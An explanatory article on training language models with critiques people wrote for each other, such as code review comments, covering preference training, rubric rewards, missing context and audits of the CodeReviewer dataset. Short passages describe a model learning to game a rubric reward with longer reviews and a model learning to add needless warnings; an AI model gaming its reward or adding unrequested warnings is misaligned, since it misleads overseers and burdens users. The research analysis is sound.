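# Using critiques written for people to train language models

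## How a critique becomes training data

A critique is a written explanation of what is wrong with a piece of work or how to improve it. Programmers, scientists, forum members and editors write critiques every day, usually about one draft and for one person. The companies and research groups that build language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now collect these texts as supervision, meaning data used to train a model to produce or prefer certain outputs. A repurposed critique is one that somebody wrote for a human reader and that a developer later used to train a model. Purpose-written feedback is commentary on a model's output by writers who know that the model or its developers will use it.

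Four kinds of critique turn up again and again in this research.

| Kind | Writer | Reader | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review comment | A programmer on the same project | The author of the code change | "This method should be private." |
| Peer review | A researcher in the same field | The paper's authors, and the editor or committee that decides on it | "The paper compares its method only with weak alternatives." |
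| Forum correction | Another member, often a stranger | The person who posted, and anyone who finds the thread later | "This fails on an empty list. Check the length first." |
| Editor's note | An editor of a book, magazine or wiki | The writer, or the wiki's other editors | "The source does not support this date." |

*Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2022) cites the first example as something reviewers often write. A private method is one that other parts of the program cannot call. The other three examples are invented.

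Code review is the most convenient source of critiques. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits a pull request, which colleagues inspect before the change is accepted. They see the change as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and comment on particular lines. GitHub, which hosts such projects, lets anyone download the diffs and comments from a public project, along with each comment's date and author's name.

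Developers want critiques like these because they are plentiful and their writers often know the work well. Li and colleagues cite a count of about 22,000 reviews a month for Qt, an open-source programming project, where 1,437 reviewers gave more than a million reviews in four years. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports tens of thousands of comments a week at Meta. Paid critiques are slower and more expensive to collect. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reports spending $40,000 on the data and human evaluations for one study. Sorting existing comments also takes time. At Meta, an average of seven contract annotators worked for 14 weeks to expand a dataset to 18,000 pairs, each made up of a usable comment and the code change that addressed it. A small language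 model trained on their decisions then added 46,000 more pairs in under a day, with an accuracy of 79 percent in tests.

### One comment, four uses

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a reviewer's comment from python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chatbots. A bot can show its user a keyboard, which the code represents as a list of rows, each a list of buttons. A contributor added a check to reject keyboards with more than two dimensions by looking at the first item of the first row. The reviewer objected that the code had not yet checked that the rows were lists. Given the malformed keyboard [1], whose only "row" is the number 1, the function would crash instead of returning False.

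The simplest way to use this comment is to train a model to imitate it. This is done by supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a model to reproduce example outputs. The diff is the input and the reviewer's comment is the target. For each word of the comment, training makes that word more probable given the diff and the preceding words. Li and colleagues prepared such pairs from GitHub projects in nine programming languages. They excluded comments by the author of the change and kept only the earliest comment on each stretch of code.

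The model learns the reviewer's wording this way, which is not quite the same as learning the reviewer's point. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, pointed out the same fault in the keyboard check but worded it differently. Its comment scored 0 out of 100 against the human one on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text, yet a coding agent that followed the Codex comment repaired the fault. Many comments also have no usable point. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) judged 48 percent of a sample of such pairs unfit for teaching a model to give actionable feedback.

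A comment is also an instruction, and somebody usually carries it out. Li and colleagues looked for comments on lines that a later commit changed, assumed that the comment had helped cause the change, and stored the original code, the comment and the revised code together. They excluded cases where several comments or several revisions overlapped. A model trained on these triplets learns to revise code in response to a comment, and Meta used its 64,000 pairs for this purpose. The same comments can serve in both roles. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) tests reworded review comments first as training text for a model that writes comments and then as instructions for a model that revises code.

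Imitation learning from language feedback, the method of Scheurer and colleagues, goes one step further and takes the comment out of the final training example. It runs as follows:

1. A model produces an output, a person writes feedback on it, and a model generates several revisions in the light of that feedback.
2. A language model picks the revision that best incorporates the feedback.
3. The original model trains to produce the chosen revision from the task alone.

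In the keyboard example, the last step would pair the request for a check with the corrected function. The reviewer's sentence is no longer needed at that point, because the model must learn to write a correct check on the first try.

Scheurer and colleagues tried the method on summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators described the most important shortcoming of each of 5,000 model-written summaries, and a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, revised them. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on the revisions to human-written ones 31.3 percent of the time, against 28.9 percent for a model trained directly on human-written summaries. Some of the benefit came from revision alone, since revisions made without feedback beat the original summaries 59.4 percent of the time. Feedback raised that to 63.9 percent, and choosing the best of five revisions raised it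 to 69.1 percent.

In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) applied the method to short Python programs, using automatic tests to decide which revisions to keep. In one example, a model had to add up every other number in a list but added up all of them. The annotator explained the mistake and how to step through the list by twos. After training on the revisions, the model solved 36 percent of test problems on a single try, compared with 26 percent before any fine-tuning and 22 percent after fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions. Both studies measured the model's own work, which is the harder thing to improve, but both relied on feedback written specifically for the purpose. Reviewers on GitHub are not required to name the most important fault or explain how to fix it.

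The history of the keyboard check also provides a pair for comparison, with the code before the comment as the worse version and the code after it as the better one. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) builds such pairs from successive rounds of debugging. Most of the text in the two versions is identical, so it marks the few pieces of the worse version that matter. Two comments can also form a pair. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) labels its examples by whether the review comments were resolved and whether the lines they referred to changed. Outside code, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) assembles pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits that undo suspected vandalism.

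Pairs like these can train a preference model, which reads a text and returns a single score, r. The training loss for one pair is

log(1 + exp(r_worse − r_better)).

If the model gives the corrected keyboard function a score of 2 and the faulty one a score of 1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss would be about 1.31, so training raises the better text's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Under the usual statistical interpretation, a one-point lead corresponds to a predicted chance of about 73 percent that a person would prefer the better text.

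A developer can then train a second model to produce outputs that score well, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and a numerical reward makes the successful ones more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate preference model. Their method, DPO, keeps the loss above but replaces each score with

β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

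Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to output y for prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model assigns to it, and β is a constant that controls how firmly training holds the model to its starting point. Training makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Either way, the pair records which output was better but not why, so it leaves out the problem with the keyboard check, which was that a row might not be a list.

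A checklist keeps more of the critic's reason. The keyboard comment easily becomes the criterion "the function returns False for [1] and does not crash", and a training score computed from such criteria is a rubric reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each criterion a weight, 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. The score is the total weight of the criteria that an output meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If the keyboard criterion is essential, and the list also has one important and one optional item, code that meets those two but crashes on [1] scores (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0, or 0.5.

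Someone or something has to check whether the output meets each criterion. Zhang and colleagues turned the keyboard comment into an automated test that runs the code. Most criteria can't be checked that way, so the usual substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that grades text. Judges can miss distinctions that a reviewer cares about. In another project, a reviewer asked for a text field with no length limit, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, suggested raising the limit from 200 characters to 400. An LLM judge counted the two comments as the same concern.

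Rubric rewards are often used with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +1, +1, −1 and −1. It then makes the outputs above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Gunjal and colleagues used groups of 16 answers to medical and scientific questions. On a medical benchmark, their best variant beat training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31 percent in relative terms.

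That result is weak evidence about repurposed critiques, though, because language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who train a model to review code in *Sphinx*, deliberately avoid reviewers' comments, which they consider too noisy. They derive their checklists from the differences between a model's attempt at a change and the code the project finally merged. They also had to add a length penalty, because a longer review tends to satisfy more checklist items even if it is no better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the score a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for quality.

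### Training the critic and training the worker

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on people's standards and intentions, and critiques are one place where people write those standards down. Rafailov and colleagues use a coding assistant to show why models need such standards. The assistant should recognise common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but when it writes code itself, it should follow the rarer good examples in its training data. Ordinary training text does not mark which examples are good and which are mistakes, but a reviewer's comment often does.

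Training can teach those standards to the model that does the work or to a critic model, which writes critiques or scores work. A model trained to imitate the keyboard comment becomes a critic, while one trained to imitate the corrected function should become a better programmer. Pairs and checklists can train either kind of model, depending on whether they compare pieces of work or judgements of it. For example, *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes 8,400 pairs for DPO. Each pair contains two issues that a model raised in a code review, and an LLM judge's scores determine which is better. Training on these pairs should improve the reviews, but the pairs give no direct evidence about the quality of anyone's code.

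Early research on critics began with a worry that people overseeing models would miss flaws in their outputs. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) pointed out that training from human feedback depends on people noticing what is wrong. Where they cannot, a model may learn to produce answers that look good but are systematically flawed. The team collected purpose-written critiques of summaries and fine-tuned models to write similar ones. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone. Chen and colleagues describe imitation learning from language feedback as a weak version of the same idea, because the overseer only has to judge an output, not produce a better one.

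A critic can improve a model's results without changing the model. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a critic to choose among eight attempts by a coding agent. On tasks where the choice could matter, it did 15.9 points better than picking at random. The same critic can also supply rewards for training, in which case the agent learns the critic's mistakes along with its standards. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) instead rewards the critic when its comments make the code easier for another model to revise.

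Whether being good at critiquing makes a model better at the task itself is a separate empirical question. Saunders and colleagues trained the same models to write summaries and to critique them. The larger models could use their own critiques to improve their summaries, while the small ones showed no improvement. Even the large models did not clearly close the gap between their ability to tell good answers from bad and their ability to explain what was wrong.

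## What a comment leaves out when a model is its reader

A reviewer notices that a function fails on an empty list and writes a comment explaining the problem. Forty lines later the same mistake appears, and the reviewer writes only "same here". The programmer who wrote the code knows what to do because the first comment explained it. If a model is trained on only the second comment and the lines beside it, that explanation is missing from the training example, and "same here" could follow almost any piece of code.

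Simple filters let such comments through. Li and colleagues kept only the earliest comment on each hunk, a block of changed lines with a few unchanged ones around it, so a "same here" gets through if it came first. Writers leave things out because their readers can supply them, and philosophers and psychologists explained how readers do this long before anyone trained a model on code reviews.

### How readers fill in the rest

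In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) introduced the term "implicature" for what a speaker suggests without saying it. He argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate by giving enough information but no more, having evidence for what they say, staying relevant and being clear. When a remark seems to fall short, the hearer tries to work out what the speaker must be thinking for it to be cooperative.

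One of his examples is close to peer review. A teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader knows that the teacher has seen the student's philosophy and knows what a reference is for, so the reader can infer that the teacher probably thinks the student is bad at philosophy and would rather not write it down. A model that trains on the letter without the hiring decision has only praise to learn from.

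Grice listed five things a hearer relies on to work out an implicature. A training example made of a diff and one comment contains only some of them.

| What the hearer relies on | What the training example provides |
|---|---|
| The usual meaning of the words, and what "this" or "it" refers to | The words, and the reference if it is to the lines shown |
| The expectation that people cooperate | Nothing directly, though a model can learn the habit from other text |
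| The setting, including earlier remarks | The changed lines and a few around them |
| Background knowledge | Little about the project, though the model may know programming in general |
| The fact that both people have all this and know it | Nothing, because the reviewer was not writing for the model |

The reviewer decided how much to leave out by judging what one particular colleague knew. Grice allowed that even when a hearer has all five kinds of information he listed, several explanations may fit a remark equally well, leaving its implication open. A developer who has a language model reword such comments before training is asking it to choose one reading. Later theorists have revised or replaced Grice's principles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, but the argument about training data needs only his observation that hearers draw on shared context.

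In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call this shared context common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation hold mutually. To add to it, one person makes a remark and the other shows that they have understood it or asks for clarification. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She asks "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". People stop checking when they believe they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes.

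Clark and Brennan also argue that people try to minimise the work they do together, so a speaker may offer something rough and let the listener ask if it isn't clear. By that standard, a terse review comment is good practice, because a puzzled programmer can ask the reviewer what it means. However, the selection rules of Li and colleagues keep the rough first comment and discard the exchange that clarified it.

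Written messages are already harder to understand than speech. Clark and Brennan note that an email arrives late and out of sequence, so the reader has to imagine the setting and remember what the message was replying to. Third parties can also read it later. A model in training is one of these third parties. It may be trained on the message years later, with no way to get clarification from the writer.

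### Requests phrased as questions and doubts

Reviewers also have social reasons to be indirect. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) found that speakers of different languages phrase polite remarks in very similar ways. They attributed this to a shared motive to limit the damage that criticism and requests can do to a person's "face", roughly the public image that person wants to keep.

The University of Southampton's teaching exercise *Social interaction and face* lists the options for someone stuck at a bus stop without money. They can demand some, apologise for the trouble and ask to borrow some, just remark that they forgot to go to the bank, or say nothing and walk home. Brown and Levinson call the remark about the bank off record. According to the university's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009), a person who speaks off record cannot be held to a particular intention. That is useful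 for the speaker, but anyone who labels the remark later has no definite answer.

In code review, "Move this constant", "Could we maybe move this constant?" and "We usually keep these in the settings file" can all be requests for the same change. *CodeReviewQA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a real case from a Python project. The code computed a list of Python versions to test against, from 3.7 to 3.10. "I think I'd prefer to write these out as literals," the reviewer wrote, and later, "I think we can also test against 3.11?" Both remarks sound tentative, but the revised code lists every version by name and includes 3.11.

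A comment's wording alone does not show what the reviewer wants. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews*, a 2024 study, counts "wrong indent?" as pointing out a problem but "Why is this needed?" as a real request for an explanation. From a maintainer who has already decided against the code, "Why is this needed?" could easily mean "take it out". Ebert (2018), in *Communicative Intention in Code Review Questions*, manually sorted 499 questions from Android code reviews by purpose. Seeking information was the most common purpose but accounted for fewer than half of the questions. Other purposes included making suggestions, requesting action and criticizing.

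Models that write review comments learn to phrase them as questions more readily than they learn to use questions this way. *Interrogative Comments Posed by Review Comment Generators* (Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh, 2025) compares questions from people and models on changes to Gerrit, a code review tool.

| Purpose of the question | Human reviewers | Models built for code review | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
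| Suggestion | 63% | 40% | 14% |
| Request for information | 23% | 57% | 73% |

The models built for code review cannot take part in a follow-up discussion, so most of their questions were requests for information they could not use. GPT-4 saw two example comments and had no extra training on reviews, so its figures don't measure the effect of such training. The study covers one project and models that are now old. The two people who sorted the human questions by purpose agreed only moderately, as one might expect if reviewers are sometimes deliberately vague. The results are about writing critiques and don't show how well the models write code.

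### Comments with more than one reader

Grice describes two adults who talk obscurely in front of a child so that they will understand each other but the child won't. Critiques often have a second audience too, and a writer may want to tell each audience something different.

Authors read a peer review to learn what to fix, while the editor or conference chair reads it to decide whether to accept the paper. "The authors may wish to compare their method with stronger alternatives" sounds like optional advice to the authors, but a chair who sees it next to a low score can read it as the reason for rejection. Training on the text without the score leaves out how much the advice mattered. The number of complaints is not a reliable measure of this either, because a reviewer who rejects a paper for one serious flaw may add ten small ones to make the case look thorough.

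Someone who corrects a forum post may also warn later readers about old software versions or security risks unrelated to the original poster's problem. These warnings make sense on a public page, but a model trained on them as feedback on the post may start adding warnings to work that doesn't need them.

*Confusion in Code Reviews*, by Ebert, Castor and colleagues, lists finding defects, passing on knowledge and encouraging people to follow coding standards among the purposes of code review. A reviewer may explain to a newcomer how the project handles memory, even when the code has nothing wrong with it. Another may write "let's wait for the database change before merging this", which is about the order of work. Centellas-Claros and colleagues regard such comments as a legitimate part of reviewing, but they object to datasets that mix them with requests for changes, because training then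 rewards a model for fluent text that sounds like a review, whatever its purpose.

### The arithmetic of missing context

The cost of leaving out context can be put into a formula. Let x be the work that the model receives, c the comment, and k everything else that the reviewer took into account, such as the project's conventions or an earlier discussion. The reviewer's choice of comment depends on both x and k, but the training data contains only x and c. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a model trained to imitate the comments ends up with

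p(c|x) = Σ p(k|x) p(c|x,k),

where the sum runs over all possible contexts k. In words, the model learns an average of what reviewers would write in each context, weighted by how often that context goes with work like x.

Suppose that a programmer writes a 30-second time limit directly into a function. In 60 percent of projects the convention is to keep such constants in a settings file, and the reviewer asks for this one to be moved. In the other 40 percent constants stay next to the code that uses them, and the reviewer asks for a short note explaining the number. The code is identical in every project. Each reviewer knows exactly what to write, but the model can learn only that the odds are 60 to 40. The uncertainty that remains is

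−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits,

which is almost as much as for the toss of a fair coin, at 1 bit. A model that always gives the more common comment is wrong in 40 percent of projects. One that picks between the comments at random, in proportion to the odds, is wrong 48 percent of the time. More examples of the same kind only make the estimate of 60 percent more precise, while one extra line of input stating the convention would remove the uncertainty entirely.

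Reviewers need this kind of information themselves. *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (2018) identifies seven types in 900 comments from three open-source projects, including where else the program uses a method or variable that the change affects, which a diff often doesn't show. Centellas-Claros and colleagues measured how common context-dependent comments are in one widely used dataset. They argue that a model trained on such comments learns to guess a review instead of inferring one.

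The harm from missing context depends on how a developer uses the comment. If the developer gives the model the comment as an instruction for revising the code, "move this constant" reveals the convention and removes most of the uncertainty, while "same here" reveals nothing. If the developer leaves out the comment and trains the model to produce the revised code from the task alone, the 0.97 bits of uncertainty return, now about where to put the constant. Missing context can therefore mislead a model about its own work as well as about other people's.

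Training on pairs of better and worse versions has a related problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call it hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They proved that standard preference training ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can fit any pattern, and pairs drawn at random. With only two versions of the code, the one that wins more comparisons ranks higher. In the example, the version with the constant moved scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

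That score doesn't depend on how much the change matters to each project. Suppose that moving the constant gains 1 point in 60 percent of projects, but breaks something and loses 10 points in the others. The average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points, yet training still ranks the move first. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which does serious harm to the few who need them.

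Their remedy is to have the model produce a range of possible scores for each output, with a wide range signaling hidden context. They tested it on chatbot data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict. That feedback was purpose-written, however, and the method detects only that context is missing. As *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) explains, the range still averages over the hidden variable. In the example, the range would show that projects differ on constants, but not which convention applies to the code at hand.

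### When reviewers say nothing

Li and colleagues' main dataset has about 4.3 million changes without comments and 2.5 million with them. To train a model to judge whether a change is ready to accept, the team treated every commented change as suspicious and labelled the others correct. They wanted to show reviewers where to look first, and predicting which changes will attract comments is useful for that. The labels are much less reliable as a measure of a change's quality.

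Imagine 1,000 changes, of which 100 have a flaw. Reviewers comment on 30 of the flawed changes and on 10 of the sound ones.

| | Comment | No comment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Sound | 10 | 890 | 900 |

If silence counts as approval, 70 of the 100 flawed changes go into training as examples of good work. They are easy to overlook because they make up only 7 percent of the changes labelled good. A model that reproduced the labels perfectly would miss 70 percent of the flaws but still get a perfect score on any test labelled the same way.

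If reviewers missed flaws purely at random, flawed changes would still attract comments 30 percent of the time and sound ones about 1 percent, so a model could learn to rank the flawed ones as riskier. A developer would only have to lower the threshold for raising an alarm. The problem is much worse if reviewers tend to miss particular kinds of flaw. Suppose 50 of the flaws are easy to see and 50 are hard, and reviewers comment on 28 of the easy ones and 2 of the hard ones. An easy flaw then has a 56 percent chance of a comment and a hard one 4 percent, which is close to the 1 percent for sound code. The model learns to treat hard flaws as nearly safe, although people most need help with those.

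Li and colleagues randomly selected as many uncommented changes as there were commented ones. In the example, that would leave 40 uncommented changes, about 3 of them flawed. This reduces the number of wrong labels, but the hard flaws still rarely appear among the commented changes.

Reviewers also leave out some flaws they have noticed. Having explained a mistake once, a reviewer may expect the author to fix the other instances, in line with Grice's rule against saying more than necessary. The dataset then labels one instance as suspicious and several identical ones as correct. A junior programmer may not want to criticise a senior one. Other reviewers run out of time or know that the code will soon be deleted. Treating uncommented work as unjudged avoids the false labels but leaves far fewer examples of good work. Experiments with peer reviews have tested another option, which is to let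 the model withhold judgement.

### Human mistakes and model mistakes

Reviewers write about the mistakes that people make, but developers want to use their comments to correct models. Models learned to program from human code, so they make some of the same mistakes. A human beginner might also have made the list-adding mistake in the study by Chen and colleagues. But a model might also call a library function that doesn't exist. A person would usually discover that on first running the program, so reviewers rarely see or comment on it.

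Suppose a type of mistake makes up 1 in 1,000 human mistakes but 1 in 20 of a model's. It will be 50 times rarer in the training data than in the work the critic will judge. A developer could give each example 50 times the weight, but if there are only two or three examples, the model may memorise them. If reviewers never saw the mistake, reweighting can't help. Comments also omit what reviewers take for granted about their colleagues, which makes the problem worse. A reviewer who trusts a colleague to have run the tests doesn't write "run the tests".

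The difference can also grow during training. For example, a model might make 100 mistakes, 80 of a kind that people make and 20 of a kind they don't. If a critic trained on human reviews catches 90 percent of the familiar mistakes and 10 percent of the unfamiliar ones, and training removes every mistake the critic catches, 8 familiar mistakes and 18 unfamiliar ones remain. The model makes far fewer mistakes than before, but 69 percent of them are now of the kind the critic usually misses, up from 20 percent.

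These numbers are invented, and the strength of the argument depends on how much human and model mistakes overlap. Experiments with forum data have started to compare the two. Feedback that people write specifically to train a model largely avoids the problem because it is about the model's own output.

### What a larger model can work out

One could reply that a good enough model can work out what reviewers mean, as their colleagues do. There is decent evidence for this when the meaning is implied by the text in front of the model. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compares how five language models and a group of people interpreted indirect remarks, and the larger models came closer to the human interpretations than the smaller ones did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise names model size and some kinds of fine-tuning as important predictors of how well a model interprets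 language in context.

Lin and colleagues tested this on code review with 72 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models read 900 real comments with the code they referred to and answered multiple-choice questions. An answer counted only if the model got it right with the options in every possible order. Most of the smallest models found the lines the comment referred to no more than 3 percent of the time, while Llama-3.1-70B found them 75 percent of the time in the easier version. Qwen2.5-72B picked the right revision 97 percent of the time, again in the easier version. Larger models were hardly better at telling whether the reviewer wanted code added, deleted or modified. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 79 percent, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 80 percent. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are much stronger,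 so the remaining failures are weak evidence about what models can do now.

The test is less informative about missing context, because Lin and colleagues kept only 13 percent of the examples they examined and discarded comments that weren't self-contained. Their results concern how well models understand and carry out a critique when the necessary information is mostly there. Some of the apparent understanding may also be memory. Lin and colleagues suspect that Llama-3.1-70B had seen the human revisions in training, because in almost half of the cases where it reproduced one exactly, it got at least one question about the same comment wrong. But the standard was also strict, since the model had to answer each question correctly with the choices in every order.

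A model can infer context only if the input contains a clue to it. In the example of the time limit, suppose the diff also shows the file's name, and the name indicates the right convention 90 percent of the time. A model that uses this clue is wrong in 10 percent of projects instead of 40, and the remaining uncertainty falls from 0.97 bits to 0.46. A small model may miss the clue, so a larger one can do better. Without a clue, the input is the same for both kinds of project, so a model of any size has to give the same answer for both or choose at random.

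Developers can also give the model more to read. Zhang and colleagues note that newer datasets include the whole pull request, the surrounding code and the structure of the project, whereas older ones often isolated single hunks. A model that can use tools, called an agent, can look for the project's conventions itself. More context doesn't always help, though. In its case studies, *AACR-Bench* (2026) identifies irrelevant material from automatic retrieval as a significant cause of incorrect review comments.

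Giving a model access to the project when it is used doesn't fix training examples that lacked that access. To fix those, a developer has to restore the project as it was on the day of the comment. Version history makes this possible for code and usually for earlier comments, but not for a decision that two programmers made over lunch or a reviewer's unstated reason for disliking a design. A colleague who didn't understand a comment like "this feels wrong" could have asked the reviewer at the time. A model in use can ask its own user about a convention, but it can't ask a reviewer to explain a comment from 2019.

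## Audits of code review comments

Much of the research on repurposed review comments draws on one dataset, CodeReviewer, which Li and colleagues published in 2022. Its comments come from more than 1,000 public projects. One part, for models that write comments, has 117,739 pairs of code changes and comments for training, 10,319 for validation and 10,169 for testing. A second part, for models that revise code in response to comments, also includes the revised code.

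Li and colleagues cleaned the comments with hand-written rules and a small classifier trained on manually labelled examples. Such rules check only a comment's surface features. One of them rejects any comment that has fewer than five words and contains "pr". Since 2024, four teams have read samples of the comments that passed such cleaning. Their audits cover data for training critic models and don't test whether any model's own code improves.

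### Nearly half of the training pairs

Centellas-Claros and colleagues published the strictest of these audits in July 2026. They drew 383 of the 117,739 training pairs at random. Two postgraduate researchers in software engineering read each pair independently and decided whether the comment was actionable feedback that a model could be expected to write from the diff alone. After discussing their disagreements, they classed 184 pairs, or 48 percent, as misaligned, meaning that a model cannot reliably learn from them to give actionable feedback.

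The two raters' agreement was 0.758 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of pairs on which the raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater rejected about half the pairs, p_e would be 0.5 and p_o about 0.88. They would then have disagreed on about 46 of the 383 pairs, which is decent agreement for a judgement like this but leaves a fair number of borderline cases.

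The margin of error for the whole training set, at 95 percent confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 383) ≈ 0.05.

Between 43 and 53 percent of the 117,739 pairs, or about 51,000 to 62,000, should therefore be misaligned. This range accounts only for sampling error. If the raters were consistently too strict, having them rate a larger sample would not correct the estimate.

The raters sorted the 184 misaligned pairs into three groups.

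| Group | Pairs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 25 | 20 comments with an unclear meaning, 5 in which the reviewer wasn't sure there was a problem |
| Not actionable | 98 | 56 questions that only ask for an explanation, 32 remarks or acknowledgements, 9 general comments on the pull request, 1 piece of chit-chat |
| Context-dependent | 61 | 44 comments that nobody could infer from the diff, 14 about other lines in the same file, 3 about another change, an earlier comment or a web link |

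Comments quoted in other studies illustrate each group. "Need some edit here?", from *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, is ambiguous. *Too Noisy To Learn* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) quotes "Why do we have this flag?", which asks for an explanation but no change. The same paper reproduces a diff in which a programmer has added the note "ArtifactBuckets?" to a list of settings. The reviewer replied, "The buckets are created via the stackset, customers don't need to provide them." The programmer can act on that, but no stackset appears in the diff, so a model that sees only the diff could at best guess that one creates the buckets.

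Context-dependent pairs are the easiest to make usable. At least 16 of the 61 refer to another line, another change or an earlier comment, which version history usually preserves. Some of the others may still work as instructions for revising code. The 48 percent figure applies to training a model to write comments from diffs alone.

### Earlier counts

Tufano, Dabić and colleagues (2024), in *Code Review Automation*, came across the problem while studying something else. They inspected 2,291 outputs of three automated review tools for Java code and discarded 574 of the test examples, or 25 percent. In 281 cases, even a person couldn't tell what the comment was asking for or referring to. Another 182 comments asked for no change, such as "Awesome work so far, Eli!" In 74 cases, the reviewer asked for a change but the programmer changed something else. These examples are particularly bad for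 a model learning to revise code, because they train it to make edits unrelated to the request.

The 25 percent describes only the inspected examples, which the team chose to include many cases where a tool had matched the human answer exactly. Such matches made up 35 percent of the inspected examples but at most 27 percent of any tool's test set, and at most 3 percent for writing comments. If tools rarely match a meaningless comment, the true share of bad examples in the full datasets is higher than 25 percent. Tufano and colleagues discarded 132 of the 412 examples (32 percent) they inspected from CodeReviewer's test set for writing comments.

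Liu and colleagues labelled 270 comments from CodeReviewer's training pairs and called 98 of them, or 36 percent, noisy. In a separate sample from the test set, they rejected 148 of 371, or 40 percent. They counted a comment as noisy if it didn't directly ask for a change that the programmer could make, or if it was hard to understand. Even with written definitions, two of the researchers reached a kappa of only 0.57 when they first labelled the same 50 comments. Their kappa rose to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements. One of them then labelled the other 220 comments, asking colleagues about doubtful cases.

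Allowing for the margin of error in a sample of 270, between 31 and 42 percent of the training comments are noisy. That range doesn't overlap with the 2026 audit's range of 43 to 53 percent, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, and the studies' different definitions are a better one. Liu and colleagues' criterion was whether a comment clearly requests a change, while the later audit's criteria also included whether a model could infer the request from the diff. If the 61 context-dependent pairs are counted as usable, 123 of the 383 pairs (32 percent) are still misaligned, which is close to the earlier counts.

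Centellas-Claros and colleagues cite noise rates of 38 percent for Tufano's team and 25 percent for Liu's, but they seem to have swapped the two. Tufano's team reported the 25 percent. The 38 percent matches a test sample that Liu's team assembled from both teams' labels, in which 274 of 726 comments were noisy.

### What developers call clear

A comment that is useless for training can still be clear to the programmer who receives it. In *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked developers what clarity means to them. They derived three qualities of clear comments from 47 earlier papers and discussed these qualities with 11 engineers at a large IT company. They then analysed 103 responses to an online questionnaire from people in 37 countries or regions with code review experience. Of the respondents, 84 worked mainly in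 development, and 52 had at least ten years' experience in their main job.

About 90 percent of respondents considered relevance to the code change important for clarity. More than 85 percent said the same of informativeness, and 79 percent of expression, which covers readability and tone. The researchers also asked how people would judge each quality, and treated a criterion as essential if at least 15 respondents brought it up. The essential criteria were that a comment:

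- relates to the change and makes sense without other comments
- has a clear intention
- gives a reason or some context
- is concise
- is polite and about the code, not the person.

One respondent wanted to see immediately "what the commenter wants me to do". Another thought that expression mattered less among people who work well together: "As long as they can understand each-other all is well."

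Two of the researchers then applied these criteria to 2,438 pairs from CodeReviewer's validation set, agreeing with a kappa of 0.87. Of the comments, 28.8 percent fell short on at least one criterion. Lack of information was the most common fault, at 19.3 percent, followed by lack of relevance at 11.4 percent and poor expression at 5.8 percent. The share of unclear comments ranged from 23 percent for projects in C to 36 percent for C++.

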